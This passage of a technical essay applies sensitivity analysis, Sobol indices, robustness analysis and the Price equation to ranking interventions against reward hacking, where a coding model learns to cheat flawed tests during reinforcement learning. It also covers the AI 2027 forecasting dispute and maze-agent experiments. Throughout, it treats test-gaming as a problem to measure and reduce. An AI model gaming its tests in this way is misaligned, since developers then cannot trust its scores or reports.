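In the example, ranges of two standard deviations on either side of the estimates run from −9 to −5 for a, from 30 to 70 for b and from 0 to 0.2 for c. When each range is rescaled to length 1, the elementary effect of a is always 4. The effect of b is 40c, which averages 4 and varies between 0 and 8. The effect of c is 0.2b, which averages 10 and varies between 6 and 14. The averages give the same ranking as the rescaled derivatives, and the variation shows that b and c interact.

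With k inputs and r starting points, the method takes r(k + 1) runs of the model. Iooss and Lemaître used five starting points for the eight inputs of their river model. After 45 runs, they could set aside three inputs that had no visible effect. *Procedure*, from the manual for the software package mogp-emulator, advises against using fewer than ten starting points if there are more than about ten inputs.

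### Sobol indices

Morris's method gives an order, but not the share of the uncertainty that each parameter causes. The Russian mathematician Ilya Sobol developed indices for this in the early 1990s, based on the variance of the outcome, which is the square of its standard deviation. The first-order index of parameter xᵢ is

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

Here E[Y | xᵢ] is the average outcome when xᵢ has a known value and the other parameters vary. The index is the share of the variance that the modeller could expect to remove by learning xᵢ. The total index is

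Tᵢ = E(Var[Y | x₋ᵢ]) / Var(Y)

where x₋ᵢ means every parameter except xᵢ. It is the share of the variance that she could expect to remain if she learned everything else, so it includes all the interactions in which xᵢ takes part. According to *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks* (2024), the two indices are equal only if the effect of xᵢ simply adds to the effect of the others.

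Puy, Becker and colleagues (2020) explain in *The battle of total-order sensitivity estimators* that modellers use the first-order index to rank parameters. They use the total index to identify parameters they can safely fix at a single value, since a parameter with a total index near zero has almost no effect, even in combination with others.

Both are easy to calculate for Y = a + b·c. If the developer learned c and nothing else, her estimate of the outcome would become −7 + 50c, which has a variance of 50² × 0.05² = 6.25. If she learned only b, it would become −7 + 0.1b, with a variance of 0.1² × 10² = 1. Learning a would also account for a variance of 1. What remains is the interaction (b − 50)(c − 0.1), with a variance of 10² × 0.05² = 0.25. The total variance is therefore

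1 + 1 + 6.25 + 0.25 = 8.5

The last column of the next table gives the result if the standard deviation of a is 3 instead of 1.

| Parameter | First-order index | Total index | First-order index if a is less certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting log-odds (a) | 12% | 12% | 55% |
| Amount of training (b) | 12% | 15% | 6% |
| Reward gap (c) | 74% | 76% | 38% |

With most models, a computer has to estimate the indices from random samples. It draws two matrices, A and B, each with N rows of random parameter values, and runs the model on every row. For each of the k parameters, it then copies A, replaces that parameter's column with the one from B, and runs the model again. This takes N(k + 2) runs in all. One common formula, Jansen's, estimates the numerator of Tᵢ as half the average squared difference between the runs on A and the runs with only xᵢ redrawn. For c, this comes to (50² + 10²) ×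 0.05² = 6.5, which is 76% of the output variance of 8.5, as in the table. Puy and colleagues compared eight such formulas on randomly generated test functions, and Jansen's was among the most accurate both at ranking the parameters and at estimating their indices.

The methods differ enormously in cost.

| Method | Runs for k parameters | 3 parameters | 10 parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derivatives | k + 1 | 4 | 11 |
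| One at a time, high and low | 2k + 1 | 7 | 21 |
| Morris, 10 starting points | 10(k + 1) | 40 | 110 |
| Sobol, N = 10,000 | 10,000(k + 2) | 50,000 | 120,000 |

A computer can evaluate a formula as short as this one 120,000 times in well under a second, so a modeller with a simple formula may as well use Sobol indices. If each run is a slow simulation, she can screen the parameters with Morris's method first. *Sensitivity analysis and uncertainty quantification of 1D models of the pulmonary circulation* (2018) used Morris's method for this reason, citing earlier evidence that its results agree well with the total Sobol index.

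She can also fit a fast approximation to a small number of runs and calculate the indices from the approximation. Iooss and Lemaître did this with 100 runs of the river model. Every index was within about 17% of the value calculated from the model itself, which had taken 70 million runs. This worked because the river model is smooth enough. With a model that jumps suddenly, an approximation might miss the jump if none of the runs reached it.

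### Reporting how uncertain the ranking is

In the example, the reward gap accounts for 74% of the variance when the standard deviation of a is 1. When that standard deviation is 3, the total variance is 16.5 and the starting share accounts for the largest part, 55%. The equation and the best estimates are the same in both cases, and only the developer's uncertainty about the starting share differs.

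*Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty* (2018) cites earlier work in which new assumptions about how the inputs vary also changed the order of the indices. A modeller should therefore report how far her ranges would have to move before the order changed. In the example, the starting share ranks above the reward gap when the standard deviation of a exceeds 2.5, meaning her estimate of the starting odds is typically wrong by a factor of 12 or more. She could easily be that uncertain if she has never tested for a rare kind of cheating, but she would not be if she has found a few cases in a large sample.

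Random sampling adds a separate error to the estimated indices. The modeller can measure it by repeating the calculation with fresh samples and counting how often each parameter ranks first. Puy and colleagues point out that changes in the order near the bottom may not matter if she only needs to identify the top few parameters. More runs will reduce this error, but they can't correct a badly chosen range.

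### Worth learning and worth changing

A parameter's first-order index measures how useful it would be to learn that parameter. *Decision-theoretic reliability sensitivity* (2021) shows that, for a forecaster whose loss grows with the square of her error, the index equals the expected benefit of learning the parameter divided by the variance of the outcome. A developer choosing between levers has a different aim, and Oakley (2009) writes in *Decision-theoretic sensitivity analysis for complex computer models* that uncertainty measured by variance may not be uncertainty about the best decision.

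Suppose she has two options, with the invented costs below. Cleaning the initial data would divide the starting odds of cheating by ten, and repairing some of the tests would reduce the reward gap by a fifth.

| Change | Final log-odds | Final share | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2 | 12% | None |
| Clean the initial data | −4.3 | 1.3% | $300,000 |
| Repair some tests | −3 | 4.7% | $100,000 |

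Cleaning the data achieves more because she can change the starting share by a factor of ten but the reward gap by only 20%. This holds even though the starting share accounts for only 12% of the variance and has a fifth of the reward gap's elasticity.

Measuring the reward gap more accurately would improve her forecast more than anything else, but it probably wouldn't change her choice. Repairing the tests lowers the final log-odds by a fifth of b·c. If b is 50, this beats cleaning the data only when the reward gap is above 0.23. If her uncertainty follows a normal curve, the chance of that is below 1%.

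The measurement becomes more useful once she takes costs into account. At her best estimates, the repair is better value, because it lowers the log-odds by 1 for every $100,000, compared with about 0.77 for the cleaning. But there is roughly a one in three chance that the reward gap is below about 0.077, which would make the cleaning better value, so she might now reasonably pay to measure the gap.

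*Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (2025) contains a similar case. When future costs and benefits were discounted at 2% a year, learning the value of one uncertain factor was worth up to €215,000. With a different discount rate, the factor's first-order index was the same, but learning its value would not have changed the best decision.

### Effect per dollar

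Conservationists have compared levers by cost for some time. Baxter, McCarthy and colleagues (2006), in *Accounting for management costs in sensitivity analyses of matrix population models*, divide the effect of changing a parameter by the cost of changing it:

effect per dollar = (∂λ/∂x) / (∂C/∂x)

where λ is the factor by which the population grows each year and C is the cost. For the helmeted honeyeater, an endangered Australian bird, elasticities favoured improving survival, but once the researchers included costs, protecting nests was better.

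*Incorporating Uncertainty of Management Costs in Sensitivity Analyses of Matrix Population Models*, by Salomon, McCarthy and colleagues, studies koalas on Snake Island in Australia, where the animals had become too numerous. Lowering survival on the island by a given percentage reduced population growth about three times as much as lowering fertility by the same percentage. But moving a female to the mainland cost $300 to $400, while giving her a contraceptive cost $100 to $120. At the midpoints of these ranges, the two methods had almost the same effect per dollar.

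Salomon and colleagues then returned to sea turtles, combining the loggerhead model of Crowder's group with rough costs for a different species in India. Population growth responded more than nine times as strongly to the survival of older turtles as to that of hatchlings. But the estimated cost of a unit change in survival ranged from $48,500 to $8.24 million for turtle excluder devices, and from $3,000 to $150,000 for protecting nesting beaches. At the midpoints of these ranges, protecting beaches has nearly six times the effect per dollar, but with the cheapest devices and the most expensive beach protection, the devices have about 29 times the effect per dollar.

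Protecting only the beaches would be a mistake even if the midpoints were right. The modelled population shrinks by nearly 5% a year, and by the same sensitivities it would still shrink by about 2% a year if every hatchling survived. Effect per dollar is a good guide for small changes, but the action with the most effect per dollar can reach its limit before it achieves enough. Salomon and colleagues suggest setting a minimum acceptable result and choosing the mix of actions most likely to reach it. In their examples, spreading the money was better for a modest target, while putting it all into the action with the greatest potential effect was better for an ambitious one.

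### Correlated parameters

The calculations for Y = a + b·c assumed that the developer's errors were independent, but they may not be. A coding model that learned in earlier training how to fool tests might cheat more at the start and also cheat more successfully, which would make a and c rise together.

Suppose the correlation between a and c is 0.5. This adds 2 × 0.5 × 1 × 2.5 = 2.5 to the variance, bringing it to 11, and the added variance can't be attributed to either parameter alone. If both are normally distributed, learning a now removes about 46% of the variance instead of 12%, because a also provides information about c. Learning c removes about 82%. These shares add up to more than 100%, so the developer can no longer treat them as separate parts of the total variance.

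She also has to interpret the 46% carefully. Measuring the starting share is now much more useful, but lowering it has the same effect as before, because cleaning the data doesn't make the tests harder to fool. The usual sampling formulas also don't work for correlated inputs, although *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (2026) lists several workarounds.

### Thresholds and the choice of scale

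Testing small changes to a parameter can mislead when the outcome has a threshold. Suppose the developer trains ten times longer, so that b is 500. With a reward gap of 0.1, cheating ends up in practically 100% of rollouts. Halving the gap to 0.05 makes almost no difference, but reducing it to 0.01 lowers the final share to 12%. Almost all of the change happens near a gap of 0.014, so an analysis confined to values close to 0.1 would suggest that the gap doesn't matter. If the developer has a limit on cheating, she can run the model thousands of times with and without each lever and compare how often cheating exceeds the limit.

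The long run also shows that the choice of scale matters, because halving the gap lowers the log-odds by 25 but hardly changes the share. When every number is known, log-odds and shares rank the levers in the same order, since one always rises with the other. Averages over uncertain values can rank them differently on the two scales, and so can variance shares.

*Transformations and Invariance in Global Sensitivity Analysis* (Plischke, 2013) gives an example in which the logarithm of the outcome is X₁ + 2X₂ and both inputs have the same variance. Their first-order indices are 20% and 80% on the logarithmic scale, but about 1% and 36% for the outcome itself, where interactions account for the rest. X₂ ranks above X₁ on both scales here, but in other cases the order can change.

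Suppose the developer expects final log-odds of −2 and has two independent doubts. There is a 10% chance that the cheat fails in the new training environment, which would lower the log-odds by 10. The length of training is also uncertain, and will raise or lower the log-odds by 1.5 with equal probability. The first doubt accounts for 80% of the variance in the log-odds and the second for 20%. For the share of rollouts with cheating, the first accounts for 12% of the variance and the second for 79%. The first doubt matters less here because the share would be below 40% even if the cheat worked, and a fall of 10 in the log-odds can only lower it to about zero.

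Borgonovo, Tarantola and colleagues (2014), in *Transformations and invariance in the sensitivity analysis of computer experiments*, favour measures that give the same answer on both scales. These measures compare the outcome's whole probability distribution, instead of its variance, before and after learning a parameter's value. But for a developer who cares about how many rollouts involve cheating, it is simpler to rank the parameters on the scale of shares from the start.

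## Checking whether the ranking survives a different model

Trying every plausible set of numbers in one simplified model won't reveal a mistake in the form of its equations. To look for such mistakes, a modeller can write a second model with different simplifications and check whether it ranks the levers in the same order. Philosophers of science call this robustness analysis, and the biologist Richard Levins wrote its best-known defence.

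### Agreement between false models

*The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (Levins, 1966) discusses populations whose genes, ages and numbers all change at once. A faithful model might need a hundred equations and hundreds of parameters, some of which would take a lifetime to measure. Biologists therefore have to simplify, and Levins thought they could not maximise generality, realism and precision together. Many fishery biologists gave up generality to make precise forecasts for particular cases. Physicists who moved into biology gave up realism and wrote general equations that left out details such as time lags. Levins preferred to give up precision. His models often assumed only that one quantity rises or falls with another, so their conclusions, like a ranking of levers, were comparisons, for instance between tropical and temperate species.

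Even a flexible model makes artificial assumptions that might be producing its result. Levins proposed studying a problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. If all the models gave the same result, he called it a robust theorem, since it depended less on any one model's simplifications.

He also gave an example of a fragile result. In a common model, a population of size x grows according to

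dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K

where r is its maximum growth rate and K is the number the environment can support. When K varies, this model implies that populations with a higher r are smaller on average, partly because they crash faster when K falls. But suppose predators also remove a fraction h of the population per unit of time, which adds the term −hx. For a constant K, the population then settles at K(1 − h/r), which rises with r. If h is 0.1, doubling r from 0.2 to 0.4 raises the population from half of K to three quarters. One extra term has reversed the effect of r.

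Wimsatt's *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981) extended the idea to measurements and experiments, and used probability to explain why agreement should count as evidence. If an argument has ten steps, each with a 10% chance of error, the chance that all ten are sound is only 35%. But if three independent arguments for the same conclusion each have a 10% chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is 0.1%.

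This calculation requires the arguments to fail independently, and Wimsatt warned that people can wrongly presume they do. Suppose three models depend on the same assumption, which has a 20% chance of being false, and all three fail if it is. Then the chance that all three fail is at least 20%, and adding a hundred more models that depend on the same assumption wouldn't bring the chance that they all fail below 20%.

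### Is agreement evidence?

In *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, Orzack and Sober (1993) doubted that agreement between models is evidence. If a modeller knows that at least one of her models is true, anything they all imply must be true. But if she knows they are all false, or doesn't know whether any is true, their agreement proves nothing. They also thought Levins was offering a way to support claims about nature without observing it.

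The replicator equation and the softmax rule both imply that if a cheat earns more than honest work, lowering its starting share can only delay its takeover. But both assume that honest work never improves. In *Physics of RL*, where skills improve with practice, a habit that starts out rare enough can lose for good because the alternative catches up first. The two equations' agreement is not evidence against this, because their shared assumption rules it out.

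Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, replied that a model is usually partly true and partly false. It combines a core C, which the modeller believes or wants to test, with convenient extra assumptions V. Suppose a result R follows from C with V₁, from C with V₂, and so on. If the V's cover every admissible possibility, R follows from C alone. They seldom do, but the wider their range, the more confident the modeller can be that R comes from C. The modeller still needs observations to choose C and plausible V's, and later to test the predictions.

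Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, works through a case that happens to involve an intervention. In the simplest model of predators and prey, the ratio of their average numbers is

predators / prey = rb/m

where r is the prey's growth rate, m is the predators' death rate, and b measures how efficiently predators turn captured prey into offspring. A pesticide that kills both species lowers r and raises m, so the prey become more numerous relative to the predators. If r falls by 20% and m rises by 20%, the ratio falls by a third. The same thing happens in models that limit the number of prey or how much each predator can eat. The simplest model also implies that both populations rise and fall in regular cycles forever, but even a slight limit on the number of prey removes these cycles. The effect of the pesticide is therefore much more likely than the endless cycles to come from what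 the models have in common.

Weisberg agrees with Orzack and Sober that comparing models does not confirm anything about the world. The comparison identifies a conditional claim, that if a system has the structure the models share and nothing else interferes, the result will follow. Confidence in that claim comes from how well this kind of mathematics has described such systems in the past. Applying the claim to a particular system also requires evidence that the system has that structure and that nothing else interferes.

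This seems a sensible standard for models of AI training. The objection applies only when models agree. If two models rank the same levers in opposite orders, at least one ranking is wrong, whether or not the models are independent.

### Two equations with opposite rankings

Suppose a cheat starts in 0.1% of rollouts with a constant reward gap D, and a developer wants to delay the point at which it reaches half of them. Under the replicator equation, the log-odds of cheating grow at the rate D. They start at −ln 999 and are zero when the share is one half, so the time is

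t = (ln 999)/D ≈ 6.9/D

Under the softmax rule, the log-odds grow at the rate 2p(1 − p)D, where p is the share of cheating. The share itself therefore grows at the rate

dp/dt = 2p²(1 − p)²D

Rearranging this and integrating from the starting share p₀ to one half gives

t = (1/2D) ∫ dp / [p²(1 − p)²] = (1/D) · [ln O + (O − 1/O)/2]

where O = (1 − p₀)/p₀ is the initial odds against cheating. Here O is 999, so the bracket is 6.9 + 499.5, and the time is about 506/D.

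The two equations may measure training in different units, so the developer can't conclude that cheating spreads 73 times more slowly under the softmax rule. She can compare how much each change multiplies the time within one equation, where a larger multiple is better for her.

| Change | Replicator equation | Softmax rule |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the reward gap | 2 | 2 |
| Halve the starting share | 1.10 | 1.99 |
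| Cut the starting share tenfold | 1.33 | 9.9 |
| Cut the starting share a thousandfold | 2.0 | 987 |

Halving the gap is better than cutting the starting share tenfold under the replicator equation, but worse under the softmax rule. To match halving the gap, she would have to cut the starting share about a thousandfold under the replicator equation but only about twofold under the softmax rule. The two equations give opposite rankings for any cut between those two sizes, which probably includes most of the cuts she could make.

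The difference comes from how slowly a rare behaviour grows. Under the softmax rule, cheating spends 89% of the time growing from 0.1% to 1%, so making it rarer adds a lot of time. Under the replicator equation, that growth takes a third of the time.

Some conclusions hold under both equations. Halving the gap is at least as good as halving the starting share, though under the softmax rule only barely. A negative gap stops the spread.

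The equations can also rank levers differently when two behaviours earn the same reward. The ratio of the more common behaviour to the rarer one grows under the softmax rule but stays fixed under the replicator equation. In the earlier example, the two behaviours started at 12% and 8%. Suppose a developer wants the rarer one and can swap the two starting shares. When failures have fallen to 1%, its share under the softmax rule is 88.5% with the swap and 10.5% without it. Under the replicator equation, the shares are 59.4% and 39.6%. Another lever that brought the share to 75% under both equations would therefore be worse than the swap under the softmax rule but better under the replicator equation.

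### Which equation is closer to real training

Geodesic leaves open how much its results depend on the softmax function, but it expects real algorithms to behave similarly. Its simulations with random batches use RLOO, which scores each rollout against the average of the others in its group. RLOO is equivalent to GRPO, the common method described earlier, if GRPO makes one update per batch and does not divide by the standard deviation of the rewards.

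The softmax rule and the replicator equation differ in how much a single cheating rollout changes the policy. Under the softmax rule, each one raises the log-odds of cheating by roughly the same amount, however rare cheating is, so if cheating appears a tenth as often, its log-odds grow about a tenth as fast. For the replicator equation to hold, each rollout would need ten times the effect when cheating is ten times rarer.

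Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't do this. In a group of 16 rollouts with one success, it makes the update about four times larger whether the successful behaviour has a share of one in a thousand or one in ten thousand, so the rarer behaviour still grows about a tenth as fast. For a very rare cheat, basic GRPO therefore looks closer to the softmax rule.

There are reasons for doubt, though. Rad and colleagues derived the replicator equation for GRPO with a penalty on changes to the policy's probabilities, and many training runs use a similar penalty. Also, neither equation accounts for behaviours sharing weights in a neural network.

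The developer can avoid an all-or-nothing choice by putting both equations into one:

d/dt ln(p/(1 − p)) = c · [p(1 − p)]ᵏ · D

Here c is a constant and k describes how strongly rarity slows growth. Setting k to 0 gives the replicator equation, and setting it to 1 gives the softmax rule. In a numerical solution, cutting the starting share tenfold multiplies the time by about 3.2 when k is 0.5, and has a larger effect than halving the gap whenever k is above about 0.27. The developer therefore only needs to know whether k is above that value. The argument about single rollouts suggests that it is, but she would have to measure the growth of a rare behaviour to be confident.

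Orzack and Sober used a similar technique to dispute Levins's claim about trade-offs. They argued that adding an adjustable coefficient makes a model more general, because setting the coefficient to zero recovers the old model. Levins objected that, in practice, someone has to look for each added factor and think about whether it belongs. Adding k is worthwhile here because the ranking depends on it and small experiments could measure it. But the combined equation still covers only one kind of uncertainty about the model's structure, and it can't represent honest work improving with practice, for example, whatever the value of k.

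### When the shape of a curve outweighs the data

The choice of equation has also caused a dispute about AI forecasting. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. A model published with it estimated when an AI system would be able to do any coding task as well as the best engineers, but faster and more cheaply. One version extended the trend in AI systems' time horizons. A system's 80% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes 80% of the time.

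The central estimates were a horizon of 15 minutes and a first doubling time of 4.5 months. The modellers gave 40 to 45% of the weight to a curve in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. On this curve, infinitely many doublings take only

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5/0.1 = 45 months

In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal pointed out in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* that the starting horizon doesn't appear in this sum, so the curve reaches infinity on the same date even if today's systems have a horizon of a nanosecond. A Reddit user ran the modellers' simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, and the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026.

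AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* accepts the algebra but rejects the test. The modellers think the doubling time depends on how capable systems are, so a lower starting horizon should come with a longer first doubling time. The curve then keeps its shape and moves to the right.

The next table compares the two interpretations with ordinary exponential growth. For each, it shows the delay in reaching a horizon of about eight working years if systems started at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, a difference of about 36 doublings. The calculation leaves out the speedup from AI helping with AI research, which the full model includes.

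| Assumption about doubling times | Delay from starting at 15 nanoseconds |
|---|---|
| Every doubling takes 4.5 months | 13.5 years |
| The first doubling takes 4.5 months, and each later one takes 10% less | 8 months |
| The same curve, but reaching its 4.5-month doubling only at 15 minutes | About 160 years |

The starting horizon can therefore be nearly irrelevant or more important than almost anything else, depending on an assumption that no range of input values would include. A sensitivity analysis of the second version alone would have ranked it near the bottom. The present doubling time is a more reliable driver of the forecast, because halving it, with everything else unchanged, halves the time to any given horizon under all three assumptions.

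The available data didn't determine the shape of the curve. titotal fitted two three-parameter curves to the 11 data points, and they fitted almost equally well, but one reached an infinite horizon by 2030 while the other gave a horizon of a few months. Six curves that arguably fitted the data put superhuman coding anywhere from 2026 to 2035, or never. The original model also treated the 10% reduction as certain, although changing it to 5% would have moved the infinite horizon from 45 months away to 90.

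The modellers liked the demonstration with six curves but still defended a curve that reaches infinity. They argued that an AI system better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon by definition, so growth must eventually be faster than exponential if such a system is possible. They said they should have given this kind of growth more weight. Their argument supports an eventual steepening, but it gives little evidence about when the steepening starts or whether each doubling should take 10% less time. The modellers acknowledged that they were still very uncertain about the curve's form.

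One modeller's median date moved from August 2027 to November 2029 after the modellers corrected the errors found by titotal and another critic and made a few improvements of their own. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a redesigned version, put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the earlier model had, largely because the modellers now expected AI to speed up research less before that point.

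The two sides also disagreed about what such a model is good for. titotal objected to people basing life decisions on it and recommended plans that would work under extreme uncertainty. The modellers agreed about the plans, but argued that people still have to make decisions that depend on these dates, and that intuition combined with a flawed model is better than intuition alone. This is a reasonable defence of publishing the model, but a weaker defence of relying on any one curve, because people's intuition about the answer can easily influence which curve they choose.

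### Choosing rival models, and when to report no ranking

A developer should first state her ranking as a comparison between specific changes, such as halving the reward gap versus cutting the starting share tenfold. "The gap matters more than the starting share" is too vague to test, because it is true for some sizes of change and false for others.

She then has to decide which assumptions to vary. Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2012) distinguish substantial assumptions, which describe the mechanism under study, from tractability assumptions, which only make the mathematics manageable. She should start with the tractability assumptions that affect how her levers work. In the coding story, these include assumptions about how rarity affects growth, whether honest work improves, and whether two categories of rollout are enough. If she doubts a substantial assumption, such as that training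 favours whatever scores well, she needs evidence about real training, because she can't test it by comparing models that all share it.

Simply counting how many models agree would be misleading. Harris argues in *Epistemic value of independent lies* that modellers can't achieve the independence that robustness arguments rely on. Schupbach thinks, in *Robustness, Diversity of Evidence, and Probabilistic Independence*, that statistical independence is the wrong measure of diversity, and prefers an approach based on eliminating rival explanations. So each new model should test a particular suspicion about where the developer's result came from. Ten versions of the softmax rule with different numbers of behaviours might reassure her that the result doesn't depend on that number, but she would learn nothing new about rarity.

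When a rival model reverses the order, she should find the point at which the order changes, such as k = 0.27, and look for evidence of which side of it real training is on. If the evidence is good, she can keep the ranking and report what it depends on. She should report no ranking if the order reverses under a model she can't rule out, for changes she could really make and inputs within her plausible ranges. She should also report no ranking if all her models agree but share an assumption that she has reason to think is false and that could affect the order.

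She can limit this to the comparisons that fail. In the example, she could report that halving the gap is at least as good as halving the starting share, but not rank halving the gap against cutting the share tenfold until someone has measured k. If she has to act before then, she might still choose to halve the gap, because this doubles the time under both equations, while the tenfold cut might lengthen it by only a third. She should then explain that she is avoiding the worst case, and not claim that the gap has the larger effect.

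## Measuring the parameters and testing the ranking on trained systems

Halving the reward gap is more effective than cutting the starting share tenfold only if a behaviour's rarity does little to slow its growth. A developer can't determine how much rarity slows growth through algebra, so she has to train some systems and measure it. She can then also use the measurements to test whether her simplified model ranks the interventions correctly.

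### Selection and transmission

Suppose cheating rises from 5% of rollouts in one batch to 7% in the next. Cheating earned more reward than honest work, which explains some of the change, but other influences may have pushed the share up or down at the same time. Biologists face the same problem with organisms. George Price derived an equation that splits the change in a trait's average into two parts:

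Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E[w · Δz]/w̄

Here z is a parent's value for the trait, w is its number of offspring, and Δz is its offspring's average value minus its own. A bar marks an average over all parents. The first term measures selection and is positive when parents with more of the trait leave more offspring. The second term measures transmission, meaning any differences between parents and their own offspring, such as those due to mutation.

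In the coding story, 5 of 100 rollouts cheat and 4 of those pass, while 38 of the 95 honest rollouts pass. Let z be 1 for cheating and 0 for honest work, and let w be the number of copies a rollout leaves in the next batch, which is one if it passes and none if it fails. The average of w is 0.42, and the covariance of w and z is 0.04 − 0.42 × 0.05 = 0.019. Selection therefore adds 0.019/0.42, or about 4.5 percentage points, to the rate of cheating. Suppose also that a quarter of the copies of cheating rollouts are honest. Transmission then subtracts (4 × 0.25)/42, or about 2.4 points, and the rate of cheating in the next batch is 7.1%.

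For a trait that a rollout either has or lacks, the covariance with reward is p(1 − p)D, where p is the share of rollouts with the trait and D is the difference in average reward between rollouts with and without it. The developer can calculate this from a single batch. If selection accounts for most of a rise in cheating, repairing the tests should help a good deal, but if transmission does, she should look for another cause before repairing them.

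The Price equation is true by definition, so it can't forecast anything by itself, and each new batch has its own covariance. Applying it to reinforcement learning also takes some interpretation, because rollouts have no offspring. A real update moves the weights only a short distance, so the share changes by a fraction of the selection term. Whatever the developer hasn't accounted for, including anything the system learned in other environments, ends up in the transmission term.

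On 3 December 2026, Apollo Research and co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework with a similar purpose. It quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the researchers checked it on several reinforcement-learning pipelines and models. They think current discussion of why traits spread relies mostly on qualitative arguments, and that measurements would give people "common ground" for testing them. A developer who knew which pressure had caused a rise in cheating would have a better idea of where to intervene, but to rank her levers she would still need to know how far each one could reduce that pressure.

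### Measuring transfer and the effect of rarity

The formula for how reinforcement learning moves the weights suggests a way to measure transfer. Let Jⱼ be the average reward in environment j and pᵢ the share of rollouts with the trait in environment i. A small step of training in j moves the weights by η∇Jⱼ, where η is the learning rate, so it changes the trait's share in i by about

Δpᵢ ≈ η ∇pᵢ · ∇Jⱼ

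The developer can estimate both gradients from rollouts. If their dot product is positive, learning to score better in j makes the trait more common in i. Dividing it by the same dot product computed entirely in j gives a rough estimate of transfer, provided the trait is about equally common in both environments. Most training programs rescale the gradient before using it, which makes the estimate rougher. A cruder method is to train briefly in one environment and measure the trait in the other before and after.

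To measure the effect of rarity, she could teach several copies of a small language model to cheat in different fractions of their rollouts, then record how fast the log-odds of cheating grow in the first few updates. In the equation that combines the softmax rule with the replicator equation, this growth rate is proportional to [p(1 − p)]ᵏ if the reward gap is the same in every copy. The log-odds should therefore grow about 9.1ᵏ times as fast in a copy that starts at 10% as in one that starts at 1%.

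This ratio is 1 under the replicator equation and 9.1 under the softmax rule. At k = 0.27, where the ranking of the two levers reversed in the last section's example, it is about 1.8. The developer doesn't need an exact value of k. If cheating grows three or four times as fast in the copy that starts at 10%, the tenfold cut in the starting share is the better lever.

But rare traits take many rollouts to measure precisely. A cheat with a 1% share appears about ten times in 1,000 rollouts. If eight of those ten pass, the estimated pass rate is 80%, with a standard error of about 13 percentage points. Reducing the error to 4 points would take about 10,000 rollouts. She could get more examples by instructing the system to cheat, but instructed cheating may succeed more or less often than spontaneous cheating.

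The result can also depend on how the developer scores the rollouts. *In open RLVR, improvement depends on the instrument* describes a small experiment in which a language model with half a billion parameters learned to solve school mathematics problems. The same run could look like a success, a failure or a reversal, depending on which reward was used to measure it, which program extracted the answers, and how the model generated text. The experiment used only one random seed, and its author is more confident about these measurement problems than about any ranking. One cause is that in many open training programs, the same function assigns the reward and measures accuracy. A reward gap measured with faulty tests correctly describes what training will reinforce, but the developer needs a separate check to find out which rollouts cheated.

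### Predicting what maze agents will prefer

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested a simplified model on far more trained systems than anyone could practically train as full-sized language models. They trained 298 agents, using 190 training pipelines, to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze. Some agents had one stage of training, and others had a second stage with a different object as the goal. In some pipelines, the maze also contained a distractor that earned no reward. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first in 100 attempts per pair.

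Training didn't determine what an agent should do when it met two unfamiliar objects, so the choices might have been erratic. For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a single score and used the scores to predict pairs they had held back. The scores correctly identified the more popular object in 89.73% of those pairs, so the agents' preferences were fairly consistent, though this figure doesn't measure how well those preferences can be predicted from an agent's training.

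For that prediction, Brown and Young developed a method called latent policy gradients. It replaces the 4.8 million weights of each agent's network with ten hidden variables, the same as the number of colours and shapes, and simulates how training would change them. An object's value is the sum of the values of its features, and the agent is more likely to choose objects with higher values. In the simplest case, training on a goal keeps raising the values of its features until the whole object reaches a fixed target. More salient features, meaning those that the network picks up more readily, receive more of the increase. If the hidden variables start at w₀, training moves them to

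w = w₀ + [(1/τ − φ · Sw₀) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] · Sᵀφ

where φ lists the goal's features, 1/τ is the target value, and the matrix S represents how salient each feature is and how easily the network confuses it with others.

Suppose the target is 5, every value starts at zero, and shapes are twice as salient as colours. Training first on red crosses and then on black crosses gives these values:

| Feature | After red crosses | After black crosses as well |
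|---|---|---|
| Cross | 4 | 4.8 |
| Red | 1 | 1 |
| Black | 0 | 0.2 |

A cross is already worth 4 when the second stage begins, so black crosses are only one point short of the target, and black gains a value of just 0.2. Black would have gained a value of 1 if the agent had trained only on black crosses. Red keeps its value even though it is no longer rewarded. If this agent later meets a red ring and a black ring, it should choose the red one about 69% of the times it chooses either, although its most recent training was on black objects.

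The real agents showed the same patterns. Values from the first stage persisted through the second. When the two goals shared a feature, that feature hindered learning about the new one, and reversing the order of the stages could change the final preferences considerably.

Brown and Young fitted one set of 57 numbers to all the agents and compared their method with four variants. Their method fitted best in every comparison. In one, they fitted the numbers only to agents with one stage of training, then predicted the preferences of agents with two stages. This is close to what a developer needs, because it tests whether the model can predict the effect of a change in training that was not in the data used to fit it.

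The variants also suggest which structural assumptions matter. Leaving out everything before the last stage made the predictions clearly worse, while including both stages but ignoring their order made them only slightly worse. Across these pipelines, the choice of goals therefore mattered more than their order, although the order had a large effect in some cases.

All the agents used the same kind of network and training algorithm, and each had a single random seed. Shape probably mattered more because of how that kind of network processes images. The method also assumes that an object's value is the sum of its features' values. This suits coloured shapes, but nobody has a similar list of features for honesty or reward-seeking. A useful intermediate step would be to use a language model with a known mixture of policies, such as the small ones that Barzdukas and colleagues built, because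 the builder can choose each policy's starting share.

### Changing what a system believes about its grader

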